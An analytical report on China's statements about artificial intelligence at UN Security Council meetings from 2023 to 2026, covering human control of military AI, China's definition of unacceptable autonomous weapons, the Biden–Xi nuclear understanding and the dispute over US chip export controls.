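# China's statements on AI at the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025

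## The Council meetings on AI and what a statement there amounts to

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each can veto a resolution. The UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions.

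The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on artificial intelligence in July 2023, the United States the second in December 2024 and the Republic of Korea the third in September 2025. China spoke at all three, as well as addressing AI at a Council briefing on science in October 2024 and at an informal meeting in April 2025. Its speakers repeatedly made three claims: that people must keep control of AI, above all in war; that some countries are using trade and technology barriers to split the world into blocs; and that the United Nations should be the main place where states govern the technology.

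### The meetings

The Council's presidency rotates every month. The country that holds it usually picks one or two themes, invites outside speakers and circulates a concept note with questions for the members. Who else may speak depends on the format. At a briefing, invited speakers report first, and those who speak after them are usually Council members. At an open debate, UN members outside the Council may also speak. Both are formal meetings with a verbatim record, the UN's official text of everything said. An Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria, is an informal gathering that Council members convene on their own initiative, and it produces no decisions or official record.

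| Date | Format and subject | Chair or organisers | Briefers | Speaker for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Briefing on AI | United Kingdom | António Guterres, Zeng Yi, Jack Clark | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN |
| 21 October 2024 | Briefing on scientific developments | Ignazio Cassis, Swiss foreign minister | Robin Geiss, Jocelyne Bloch, Grégoire Courtine, Amin Awad | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN |
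| 19 December 2024 | Briefing on AI | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | António Guterres, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Fu Cong |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting on AI | Greece, with France and the Republic of Korea | Giannis Mastrogeorgiou, Yasmin Afina, Charlotte Scaddan | No official record |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate on AI | Lee Jae Myung, president of the Republic of Korea | António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Ma Zhaoxu, vice foreign minister |

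The Swiss meeting covered several technologies, including AI. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described the meeting as a signature event of Switzerland's presidency (*Briefing on “Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments”*, 2024). The discussion was wide-ranging, according to the Chinese edition of the official record, the UN Security Council's *第九七五三次会议* (2024). Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, spoke about quantum technology and the danger that people could lose control of a future general AI. Bloch and Courtine, a neurosurgeon and a neuroscientist, described implants that use AI to read a paralysed patient's intention to walk. Courtine added that their patients could already steer drones by thought alone. Awad, who had decades of experience in humanitarian work, recalled waiting near the Iraqi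 border in 1991 with a protective suit and antidotes that the civilians around him did not have. Cassis asked how states could still uphold the UN Charter and the laws of war amid such changes. Fu's speech that day therefore covered cyberattacks, deepfakes and general science policy as well as AI.

The December meeting was about AI alone. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four questions from the American concept note: how to ensure responsible development and use of AI, how to govern it while narrowing digital divides, how to reduce its risks without a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation, and what safeguards its military uses need. Two of the briefers made points that suited China, although both work in the United States. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called for free and open-source models and said many governments would not accept a handful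 of companies controlling what their citizens read. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, regretted that so much innovation is concentrated in a few very large corporations and select nations. Fu then complained, with Blinken in the chair, that a small group of countries wanted to keep AI for itself, and these two briefers' remarks gave the complaint some support.

The Arria-formula meeting of April 2025 dealt with more practical questions. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the organisers asked how open and trustworthy AI could support peace, how the UN and the Council could use it responsibly, and how peace operations should respond to cyberattacks, hate speech and disinformation. The briefers were a Greek government adviser on foresight, a researcher from the UN's disarmament institute and a UN official who works on information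 integrity. UN television broadcast the meeting and any UN member could attend. However, the meeting is the weakest of the five occasions as evidence, because there is no verbatim record and therefore no official wording of China's contribution.

Korea's open debate in September 2025 was the largest of these meetings. Presidents and prime ministers spoke on the first afternoon, and at a later sitting Türkiye's deputy foreign minister said the debate was in its third day. China sent a vice foreign minister, having sent its ambassador to earlier meetings. The change probably had more to do with timing than with any new priority, since ministers come to New York anyway for the General Assembly's annual high-level week.

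The questions had changed too. None of the four American questions in 2024 mentioned the Security Council. Three of the four Korean ones, as given in Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were about how the Council could help ensure responsible use of AI, address the most immediate risks of misuse, and strengthen other international efforts. The fourth was about how states could use AI to advance peace. Ma said more about the Council's duties than Fu had, at least partly in answer to the host's questions. Other differences between the speeches may also reflect what each host asked.

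### The starting point in July 2023

Zhang Jun, Fu's predecessor, set out the position that the later speeches build on, including all three claims that China made in 2024 and 2025. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) offered five principles as preliminary observations. The first was to put ethics first so that AI would not turn into a "runaway wild horse", while leaving each country free to build a system of rules that fits its own conditions. The second was safety and controllability, including the human ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". The third was fairness and inclusiveness, meaning equal access for developing countries, and Zhang accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony through exclusive clubs. The fourth was openness, which covered exchange across borders and opposition to decoupling, the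 cutting of trade and research ties between economies. The fifth was peaceful use, under which Zhang suggested that the Council study AI's effects in conflicts and urged states not to seek military dominance through AI.

Zhang also took credit for first bringing emerging technologies to the Council, through a meeting that China hosted in May 2021. Fu (2024), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, repeated the point and called the meeting the Council's first discussion of emerging technologies. It was an Arria-formula meeting, as Zhang had acknowledged, so the Council itself did not hold it.

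### What a statement does

A national statement in the Council binds nobody, including the country that makes it. Only the Council's decisions have legal force, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Countries typically use much of a statement to present their own record. In December 2024, Fu went through China's 2017 AI development plan, its 2021 ethics code and its 2023 rules on generative AI, which Fu called the first of their kind in the world, before turning to proposals.

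Still, officials draft these speeches with care. The Chinese mission published a full English text of Fu's October speech, dated the day of the meeting. The record of a formal meeting then preserves each speech under the country's name, where other governments can find it and use it. Fu used the words of Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, this way in October 2024, citing a warning about a world split into two markets and two sets of rules. Two months later the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, quoted a text against its sponsor. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he read out a phrase about a "non-discriminatory business environment" from an AI resolution that the United States had sponsored in the General Assembly, then pointed out that Washington had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days before. Critics can use a prepared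 speech in the same way. If a government has told the Council that machines must not kill on their own, or that export barriers endanger peace, they can quote that statement when its actions contradict it.

China's statements carry some weight because it holds a veto, and they give other members an early idea of which Council texts on AI it might let through. They are much poorer evidence of what China's armed forces do with AI, or of what its diplomats would accept in a treaty. Votes are better evidence of what China would accept in a treaty, because a vote applies to fixed wording that other states helped shape. In autumn 2024, for instance, Security Council Report noted that every Council member except Russia had voted in a General Assembly committee for a draft resolution on military AI. China's vote for that text is harder to reinterpret later than a general appeal for prudence.

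None of these meetings produced a Council resolution on AI. The closest outcome was a presidential statement of 21 October 2024. The Council's president issues such statements on behalf of all fifteen members, so each member has to agree to the text, but they rank below resolutions. The United Nations' *Continuation and closure of previous Security Council meeting 9753* (2024) notes that the Council agreed on the text without further deliberations. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) opens by reaffirming the Council's responsibility for peace and adds that scientific developments can play a role in upholding it. Switzerland, which drafted the text, later summed it up as a resolve to take scientific advances into account more systematically, which is a promise about science in general. China agreed to the statement, and Fu said the same day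 that China supported the "gradual inclusion" of science and technology in the Council's work.

The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, did more on AI than the Council. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one proposed by the United States and one by China. In August 2025 it set the rules for a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The Council's members still disagreed about whether it should take up AI at all.

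### How to read the texts

Fu and Ma spoke in Chinese, so every English version of their words is a translation. The UN publishes its verbatim records in each of its six official languages. According to the cover note on English editions, including the UN Security Council's *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024), they contain speeches made in English and translations of the rest. According to the cover of the December record, delegations should submit corrections to the original languages only. The Chinese edition is therefore the one to check when the exact wording matters.

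Some differences in wording are harmless. In the UN's English record for December 2024, Fu said that AI is not "a cake to be divided among a small group of people". The state-owned newspaper China Daily printed the line twice within three days, in two articles by Minlu Zhang, using "cake" in *China's envoy* (2024) and "pie" in *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

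Differences in translation can also mislead. American officials use the phrase "small yard, high fence" for strict controls on a limited set of technologies, and Chinese diplomats use it as a criticism. The usual Chinese version, 小院高墙, literally means "small courtyard, high wall". In October 2024 the Chinese mission translated it back into the American phrase, but in December the UN's translators wrote "small enclaves with high walls". Anyone who searched the December record for the American wording would find nothing and might think Fu had dropped the criticism.

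China's description of the UN's role also changed only in translation. The mission's English text for October 2024 calls the UN a "main platform" for governing technology, while the December record and the foreign ministry's account of September 2025 use "main channel". The October speech in Chinese already has 主渠道, "main channel", so the change in the English wording doesn't show that China raised its demand between October and December.

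The English and Chinese versions of Fu's statement differ in what they accuse AI of doing in Gaza and Lebanon. In the mission's English, Fu said that algorithms run by AI and remote manipulation had caused an "unimaginable disruption in civilian casualties" there. The Chinese in the UN Security Council's record is clearer and more careful. In it, Fu says we have seen in those conflicts that such algorithms and remote manipulation *can cause* (可以造成) unimaginable destruction and civilian casualties. Unlike the English, the Chinese does not quite attribute actual deaths to AI, though few listeners would have missed the implication.

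The two most convenient sources for the September 2025 meeting are both poor for close reading. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) is a four-paragraph summary in reported speech. It is good evidence of what the ministry wanted to stress, but a phrase missing from it may well have been in the speech. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) covers the meeting at length, but speech-recognition software produced it, and the UN warns that it is not an official record. It renders the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as "Joshua Vencio" and Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, as "President Bergouis". A missing "not" in a sentence on weapons would be much harder to spot than these mangled names. The text to quote is the official verbatim record, S/PV.10005,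 preferably in Chinese and alongside the mission's own full text. The Arria-formula meeting of April 2025 has no official verbatim record, only the broadcast and whatever text the mission chose to publish.

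## Military AI and human control

China's speakers kept up the demand for human control, but what they asked states to do about it changed from speech to speech.

| Meeting | On human control | On weapons and war |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Keep AI under human control "at all times" | Prevent autonomous killing by machines; condemn misuse that breaks the laws of war, with Gaza and Lebanon as examples |
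| December 2024 | Keep improving the technology so that it stays under human control | Prudence, above all from major powers; respect for other countries' security concerns; no arms race; no proliferation; human control of nuclear weapons |
| April 2025 (informal) | Human control, with explainability and predictability | No official wording |
| September 2025 | Ensure that AI remains under human control | Prevent lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention"; prudence; no arms race; action against misuse by terrorists and criminals |
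| September 2026 | Humans always keep the final decision | Prudence; no strategic misjudgement or arms race; no indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians |

The October 2024 wording is the broadest. Fu asked states to prevent machines from killing autonomously and made no exception for weapons that a person could switch off. His examples were Gaza and "remote manipulation" in Lebanon. In Gaza, according to the Israeli magazine +972, the army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, and officers then approved strikes, sometimes after about twenty seconds. The army denied using AI to identify militants. The Lebanon example probably referred to the pagers that exploded there in September 2024. On these accounts, people made the decision to kill in both places, so a rule against autonomous killing would not have applied to either.

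In December, two months later, Fu did not repeat the line about killing or mention Gaza and Lebanon. According to the UN Security Council's record, he instead asked the major powers to weigh the consequences of military AI and respect each other's security concerns to avoid miscalculation, which is the language of arms control between rivals. His demand for human control also softened. In October he said that AI must always remain under human control, but in December he called for "constantly" improving the technology's safety and reliability to that end, which any government can say it is doing.

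The two words that China added in April 2025, explainability and predictability, had also been used before, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of China's position that Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. There they are mainly demands on developers. They also matter in war, because an officer who can't predict what a system will do after launch has little control over it, even if that officer decides when to launch it.

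In September 2025, Ma called for efforts to "prevent the emergence" of lethal autonomous weapons "without human intervention". The first phrase suggests stopping the weapons' development as well as their use, but the second limits which weapons are covered. In the United Nations transcript of the same meeting, Guterres called for a ban on such weapons when they operate "without human control", and wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Pakistan's defence minister wanted to prohibit applications without "meaningful human control", and Panama's foreign minister asked for human oversight at all critical stages. Ma did not say that the intervention had to be meaningful or at what stage it had to happen. Someone who launches a weapon and then leaves it to operate alone has intervened once, so Ma's wording might not cover that weapon. But the wording comes from a machine-made transcript of an interpreter,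 and the word "intervention" alone cannot establish what China meant.

Ma also added misuse by terrorist groups and criminal networks, which moved some of the attention from governments to their common enemies. The concern is real, and Guyana's foreign minister told the same meeting that autonomous weapons are cheap and easy to produce. China also has little to give up on this issue. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs left autonomous weapons, human control and terrorists out of its summary of the speech, and kept only a "bottom line" of peaceful use, security and controllability.

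The latest wording is the most specific about where control should lie. Fu told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that humans must always hold the final power of decision (最终决策权), according to a state television report carried by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This could mean that a person must approve every strike, or only that a person must be able to cancel one, which is a much weaker requirement when a machine acts in seconds. Fu also opposed using such weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, which the laws of war already forbid with any weapon.

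At a Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change on 24 November 2026, Fu warned that AI and unmanned systems could drive escalation. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) does not mention human control, but it is a short news report, so the omission is weak evidence that Fu dropped the point.

### The nuclear understanding

The most concrete item in any of these speeches was the affirmation by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made it in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. The United States, Britain and France had taken that position in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

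Blinken and Fu both reported the understanding to the Council a month later. In the UN Security Council's record, Blinken said the presidents had affirmed that "only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons". Fu, in the UN's translation, spoke of upholding "the decision that nuclear weapons must be under the control of humans". Blinken was describing human control over the decision to use the weapons. Fu described human control over the weapons themselves, and by "decision" he seems to have meant a policy that the two countries had already adopted.

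The difference probably comes from Chinese grammar. China's account of the Lima meeting uses the phrase 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which ends with 决定 ("decision"). The phrase can mean either maintaining human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons or maintaining a decision that humans control their use. The first reading matches the American text, and nothing suggests that the governments disagreed about what they had affirmed.

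The understanding between the Chinese and US leaders in Lima is limited. It is a statement with no means of verification, and it covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. It also applies only to the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still classify a radar signal as an incoming missile, estimate how many minutes remain and rank the possible responses. A president who then ordered a launch would have made the decision, but based largely on the system's output. The pledge does rule out a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and China had not joined the United States in ruling this out before Lima.

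In September 2025, Ma did not mention nuclear weapons or Lima, and neither did Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who spoke next. At the same meeting, Guterres said that any decision on using nuclear weapons must rest with humans, and Pakistan called for communication between states on AI and nuclear weapons. The American government had changed since Lima, and Kratsios rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Ma may have seen little point in citing an understanding with Biden.

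Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 was an obvious occasion to renew it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due that November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list includes nothing on AI and nuclear weapons. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi's remarks on AI include the sentence "AI must be kept under human control" but don't mention nuclear command.

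China's published results neither renew nor withdraw the Lima pledge. The new channel deals with a different danger, that one side mistakes an accident involving AI for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In a crisis, a working channel might well do more good than repeating the pledge of human control, but it is no substitute for a promise about who may order a launch.

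### What the weapons wording covers

In December 2024 and September 2025, China's speakers referred the Council to a position paper on military AI that China had submitted in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Much of Fu's December 2024 speech follows the paper closely. In the paper, China asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent, to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage and to avoid strategic miscalculation. It also asks them to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Zhang had mentioned a similar "stop button" for AI to the Council in 2023.

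The 2021 paper does not define the weapons that states should forbid. For that one has to turn to two working papers that China gave the CCW's group of government experts, in 2018 and 2022. In the second, China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five basic characteristics:

1. *Lethality*: it carries enough payload to kill.
2. *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
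3. *Impossibility of termination*: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. *Indiscriminate effect*: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. *Evolution*: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what humans expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must respect the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

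China introduces the five characteristics with the words "include but not limited to", so it is not entirely clear whether a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. The natural reading is that it must, since if any one were enough, every rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal. This reading makes the category very small, because each condition excludes some weapons.

States have not agreed on how to regulate weapons that use AI. Russia's Nebenzia told the Council in December 2024 that the Geneva experts had yet to agree even on terminology, and concluded that rules were premature. China has gone further than Russia. In April 2018, its delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2025, Ma called for preventing the "emergence" of such weapons. If China meant that word literally, this goes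 further than its 2018 position because it would also cover development.

### A loitering munition with a recall button

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Such weapons are widely used. Pakistan's defence minister told the Council in 2025 that the recent fighting with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions against another. Pakistan was a party to that conflict, so its account of the weapons is not neutral.

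An army might launch a weapon to hunt air-defence radars. Its software compares signals with a stored library, chooses a radar and attacks it without human approval. An operator follows the flight and can call off the attack until the last few seconds.

This munition is lethal, so it meets China's first condition. It probably does not meet the second, because a person supervises it throughout, and it clearly does not meet the third, because that person can stop it. It does not meet the fourth, because it is built to attack only radars. It also does not evolve, because its library does not change in flight. China's definition therefore does not forbid the munition, which falls into the acceptable class provided that the operator can really intervene and the attack is otherwise lawful.

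Jamming is routine in modern war. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the munition, and it carries on alone. It then fits neither of China's two classes. It no longer qualifies as acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it still discriminates between targets and still doesn't learn, so it isn't unacceptable either.

Broader definitions treat the original munition, with its link intact, quite differently:

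| Definition or demand | Is the munition an autonomous weapon? | Is it forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 working paper | Yes, of the acceptable kind | No |
| US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons | Yes, because it selects and engages targets without further human input | No, but it must pass reviews |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021 | Yes, for the same reason | Not against radars, within limits on area, duration and supervision; yes if designed or used to target people |
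| Guterres to the Council, December 2024 | Yes | Yes: no country should rely on AI "to select or engage targets autonomously" |

A broader definition would bring the munition under rules on where, for how long and against what it may operate, without necessarily banning it. The Red Cross, for instance, would let an army use it to hunt radars but not soldiers. China's second class includes a condition on stopping the weapon, but no comparable condition on time or area.

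China's New York and Geneva texts can differ widely, as this example also shows. Taken literally, Fu's October 2024 demand to prevent autonomous killing would cover a munition of this type whenever people died in the attack, because the machine picked the target. The same weapon is acceptable under the Geneva definition. When a Chinese diplomat mentions autonomous weapons in the Council, it is safer to assume the narrower Geneva meaning, because China wrote that one down for negotiators.

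### Votes, summits and programmes

China has been more willing to vote for general principles than for work on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it backed a draft resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee. Korea and the Netherlands had proposed the draft, and the Korean ambassador told the Council that 165 states had supported it. According to the United Nations transcript, the UN disarmament researcher Yasmin Afina told the informal meeting in April 2025 that the text mattered because it invited states, for the first time, to look at military AI beyond lethal autonomous weapons. The draft also affirmed that international law applies to such systems. By supporting it, China committed itself to talks and to law that already bound it.

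In 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which banned nothing but asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report back. More than 150 states voted in favour, and China abstained. China has long preferred to keep the issue in Geneva, where the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus and any state can block a result. That preference may explain the abstention, but it is still an odd vote for a government that says machines must not kill on their own.

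China has stopped endorsing the joint texts of the summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. It endorsed the general "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024 it attended but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action", which about 60 countries supported. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration and that China and the United States did not. None of these texts is binding, so signing would have created no legal obligations. China also did not endorse the Paris declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons, which 27 states from Europe, Africa and Latin America had endorsed by April 2025, according to Afina.

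China has tended to accept general wording and to withhold support as texts become more specific or advance the process. This explains its record better than its objection to small groups drafting rules for everyone else does. That objection may explain some of the record, since Western governments and their partners wrote most of these documents. But it doesn't explain why China signed the text of a summit hosted by the Netherlands in 2023, or why it abstained that year in the General Assembly, where every UN member had a vote.

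Meanwhile, China's armed forces are buying AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military contracts related to AI from 2020. It found purchases for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles, and estimated total AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. Because the report covers only public contracts from 2020, its estimate is a poor guide to current spending. China was still pursuing the technology in September 2025, when it showed a range of unmanned aircraft, ground robots and underwater vehicles at a military parade three weeks before Ma spoke to the Council.

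Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China's position is that armies will use AI and should do so responsibly. Its weapons programmes do not contradict that position, and observers cannot tell from a parade whether an operator has to approve each attack. But the programmes give China a reason to keep any ban narrow.

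### What the narrow definition costs China

Critics have made that charge since China first set out its definition. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, argued in 2018 that China was being strategically ambiguous, because it could support a ban in principle while defining the banned weapons so narrowly that it could keep developing its own. The five conditions in China's definition support her argument. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody can stop, that kills regardless of target and that changes its own behaviour in unexpected ways, because it would be as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy. China could sign a treaty against such weapons without giving up any weapon it is known to have, and still press the United States to sign.

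The best defense of a narrow ban is that narrow bans are the ones states adopt. In 1995 the CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, but did not ban other military lasers. China cited that protocol in 2016 as a model for autonomous weapons. A ban on the worst cases would establish that some autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, and states could widen it later. China's requirement that people be able to suspend weapons in its second class *at any time* would also be a serious constraint, because it would rule out sending autonomous drones where the enemy can cut the communications link, which is where autonomy is most useful.

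This reply has some merit, but the comparison with lasers is weaker than it looks. Blinding lasers were practical weapons that armies could have bought, so states gave something up by banning them, whereas nobody is known to want the weapon in China's first class. A duty to keep a working off switch would require China to give something up, but so far China has offered it only as a principle for responsible states. Proposing it as a binding rule, and explaining what happens when the link fails, would answer most of the critics' objections.

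## Opposition to technology blocs and export barriers

China's demand for human control applies to every country. Its complaint about technology barriers is mainly about the United States, though no Chinese speaker named that country when making it in the Council. Fu made the case most fully in October and December 2024, in four steps:

1. Barriers that rest on ideology deny other countries, above all developing ones, equal use of new technology.
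2. Decoupling breaks supply chains and the market rules behind them.
3. The countries responsible cite national security, but they want to keep a monopoly and hold rivals back.
4. The world then splits into camps, which endangers peace.

The fourth step in the argument makes technology blocs and export barriers a matter for the Security Council, which does not settle trade disputes. In October 2024 Fu said that "man-made divisions" would harm international peace and security more than the risks of the technology itself. This was a strong claim, since the same speech warned of machines that kill on their own. The comparison does not appear in the published versions of China's later statements.

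### How the wording changed

| Meeting and chair or presidency | China's wording | US controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Switzerland | "Large yard with Iron Curtain"; security as an excuse for monopoly | Chip and equipment rules of 2022, widened in 2023 |
| December 2024, United States | "Small cliques"; AI is not a cake for a few; no ideological barriers | The same, plus the package of 2 December |
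| April 2025 (informal), Greece | No "overstretching" of national security; no artificial barriers | The same, plus worldwide limits on chips, due to bind from May |
| September 2025, Republic of Korea | No decoupling, severed supply chains or "overstretching" | Worldwide limits withdrawn; some sales to China allowed again |
| September 2026, France | Each state's right to choose its AI products; split standards as a security hazard | Some stronger chips open to licensing; new notice on Chinese-owned firms abroad |
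| November 2026, Latvia | No "overstretching", barriers or "bloc confrontation" | New rule on remote access to chips |

The October 2024 speech was the harshest. Fu accused some countries of a Cold War mentality and of trying to "unscrupulously strangle" foreign technology companies. The "Iron Curtain" line referred to Washington's "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. According to Fu, the controls had widened and now divided countries into blocs.

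Fu was more restrained in December, when Blinken chaired the meeting. According to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), Fu "firmly" opposed cliques and discriminatory barriers and said that decoupling disrupts production, but he did not repeat the charge that security was a pretext for monopoly. The milder tone is surprising because the United States had announced a large new set of controls 17 days earlier. It may reflect courtesy to the chair or the meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima the month before.

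In April 2025, China's representative reduced the complaint to one clause, opposing "overstretching the concept of national security and artificially erecting technological barriers", according to the United Nations transcript. This wording implies that China accepts some security controls as legitimate but objects to how far they extend. Ma used it again in September 2025, together with the older language on decoupling and the "small yard".

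Fu told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that every state has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the laws of the market. He still attacked exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to pick sides, but said more about the consequences than the motives. He said such practices would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, creating a serious hazard for global security. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit the same day, as *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구* (2026), from China's state radio broadcaster CRI, also reported. In November, eight days after Washington tightened its rules again, Xinhua quoted only one sentence from Fu on the subject.

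China's tone therefore did not simply follow the severity of the controls. It was sharpest when Switzerland was in the chair, before the December package of controls, and milder when the United States was in the chair after it. Six occasions are too few to establish a pattern, especially as news summaries are the only published source for the last two.

### The controls behind the complaint

China's objections are clearly aimed at the chip export controls that the US Commerce Department introduced in October 2022. Companies need a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive American technology without permission. The rules cover many foreign goods made with American tools or software, so a factory in Taiwan may need US permission to ship a chip to China.

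In October 2023 the department tightened the test, because Nvidia had been selling chips to China with connections just slow enough to fall outside it. One measure now multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A score of 4,800 triggers the strictest controls, and Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992. The same revision extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop resale to China. These rules were in force when Fu spoke of an Iron Curtain.

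The package of 2 December 2024 added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips at the speed they need.

American policy then changed several times in 2025:

- **January:** The outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide "diffusion" of AI. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely. About 120 other countries faced national caps of roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, unless they reached an agreement with Washington.
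- **April:** The Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits.
- **May:** It announced the withdrawal of the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply.
- **August:** It let H20 sales resume, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
- **September:** Five days after Ma's speech, it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this extension in November, for a year, as part of a trade truce.

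The United States again both eased and tightened its chip export controls in 2026. In January the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. On 31 May, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), it confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply the most advanced chips to any company with a parent based in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Critics said Chinese firms had been able to buy such chips abroad for 18 months, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap in the rules.

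The rule of 16 November 2026 covers rented computing power, which lets a company train a model over the internet on chips in a foreign data centre. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Chinese companies had used chips this way when they could not buy them. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It also gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November as the date it took effect.

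The "small cliques" are harder to identify. In 2024 Fu probably meant the arrangement in which Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, matched some American restrictions. By September 2026 the most likely target was Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States had brought together to secure AI supply chains. The reference to a right to choose products was plausibly aimed at the US Commerce Department's warning to companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law. The warning originally included the words "anywhere in the world".

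### Is security a pretext?

The US government's official reason for the controls is that the chips have military uses. Announcing the 2022 rules, the Commerce Department said China used such technology to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. It again cited advanced weapon systems and the military uses of AI when it announced the December 2024 package. The controls cover the whole country, not only the army, because the department believes Beijing deliberately removes the barriers between civilian and military research, and an American seller cannot know where a chip will end up.

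There is some evidence for this. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 Georgetown University study of the Chinese military's public purchase records, identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The number is tiny, but the purchases show that the Chinese military wanted these chips and could get them through ordinary suppliers. Fu's claim that the barriers have only a "far-fetched" relation to national security is therefore wrong.

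But American officials have also stated aims beyond keeping chips out of military use. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls denying computing power to adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The revenue deals are harder still to explain on security grounds alone, because a 15 per cent fee does not make a chip less useful to an army.

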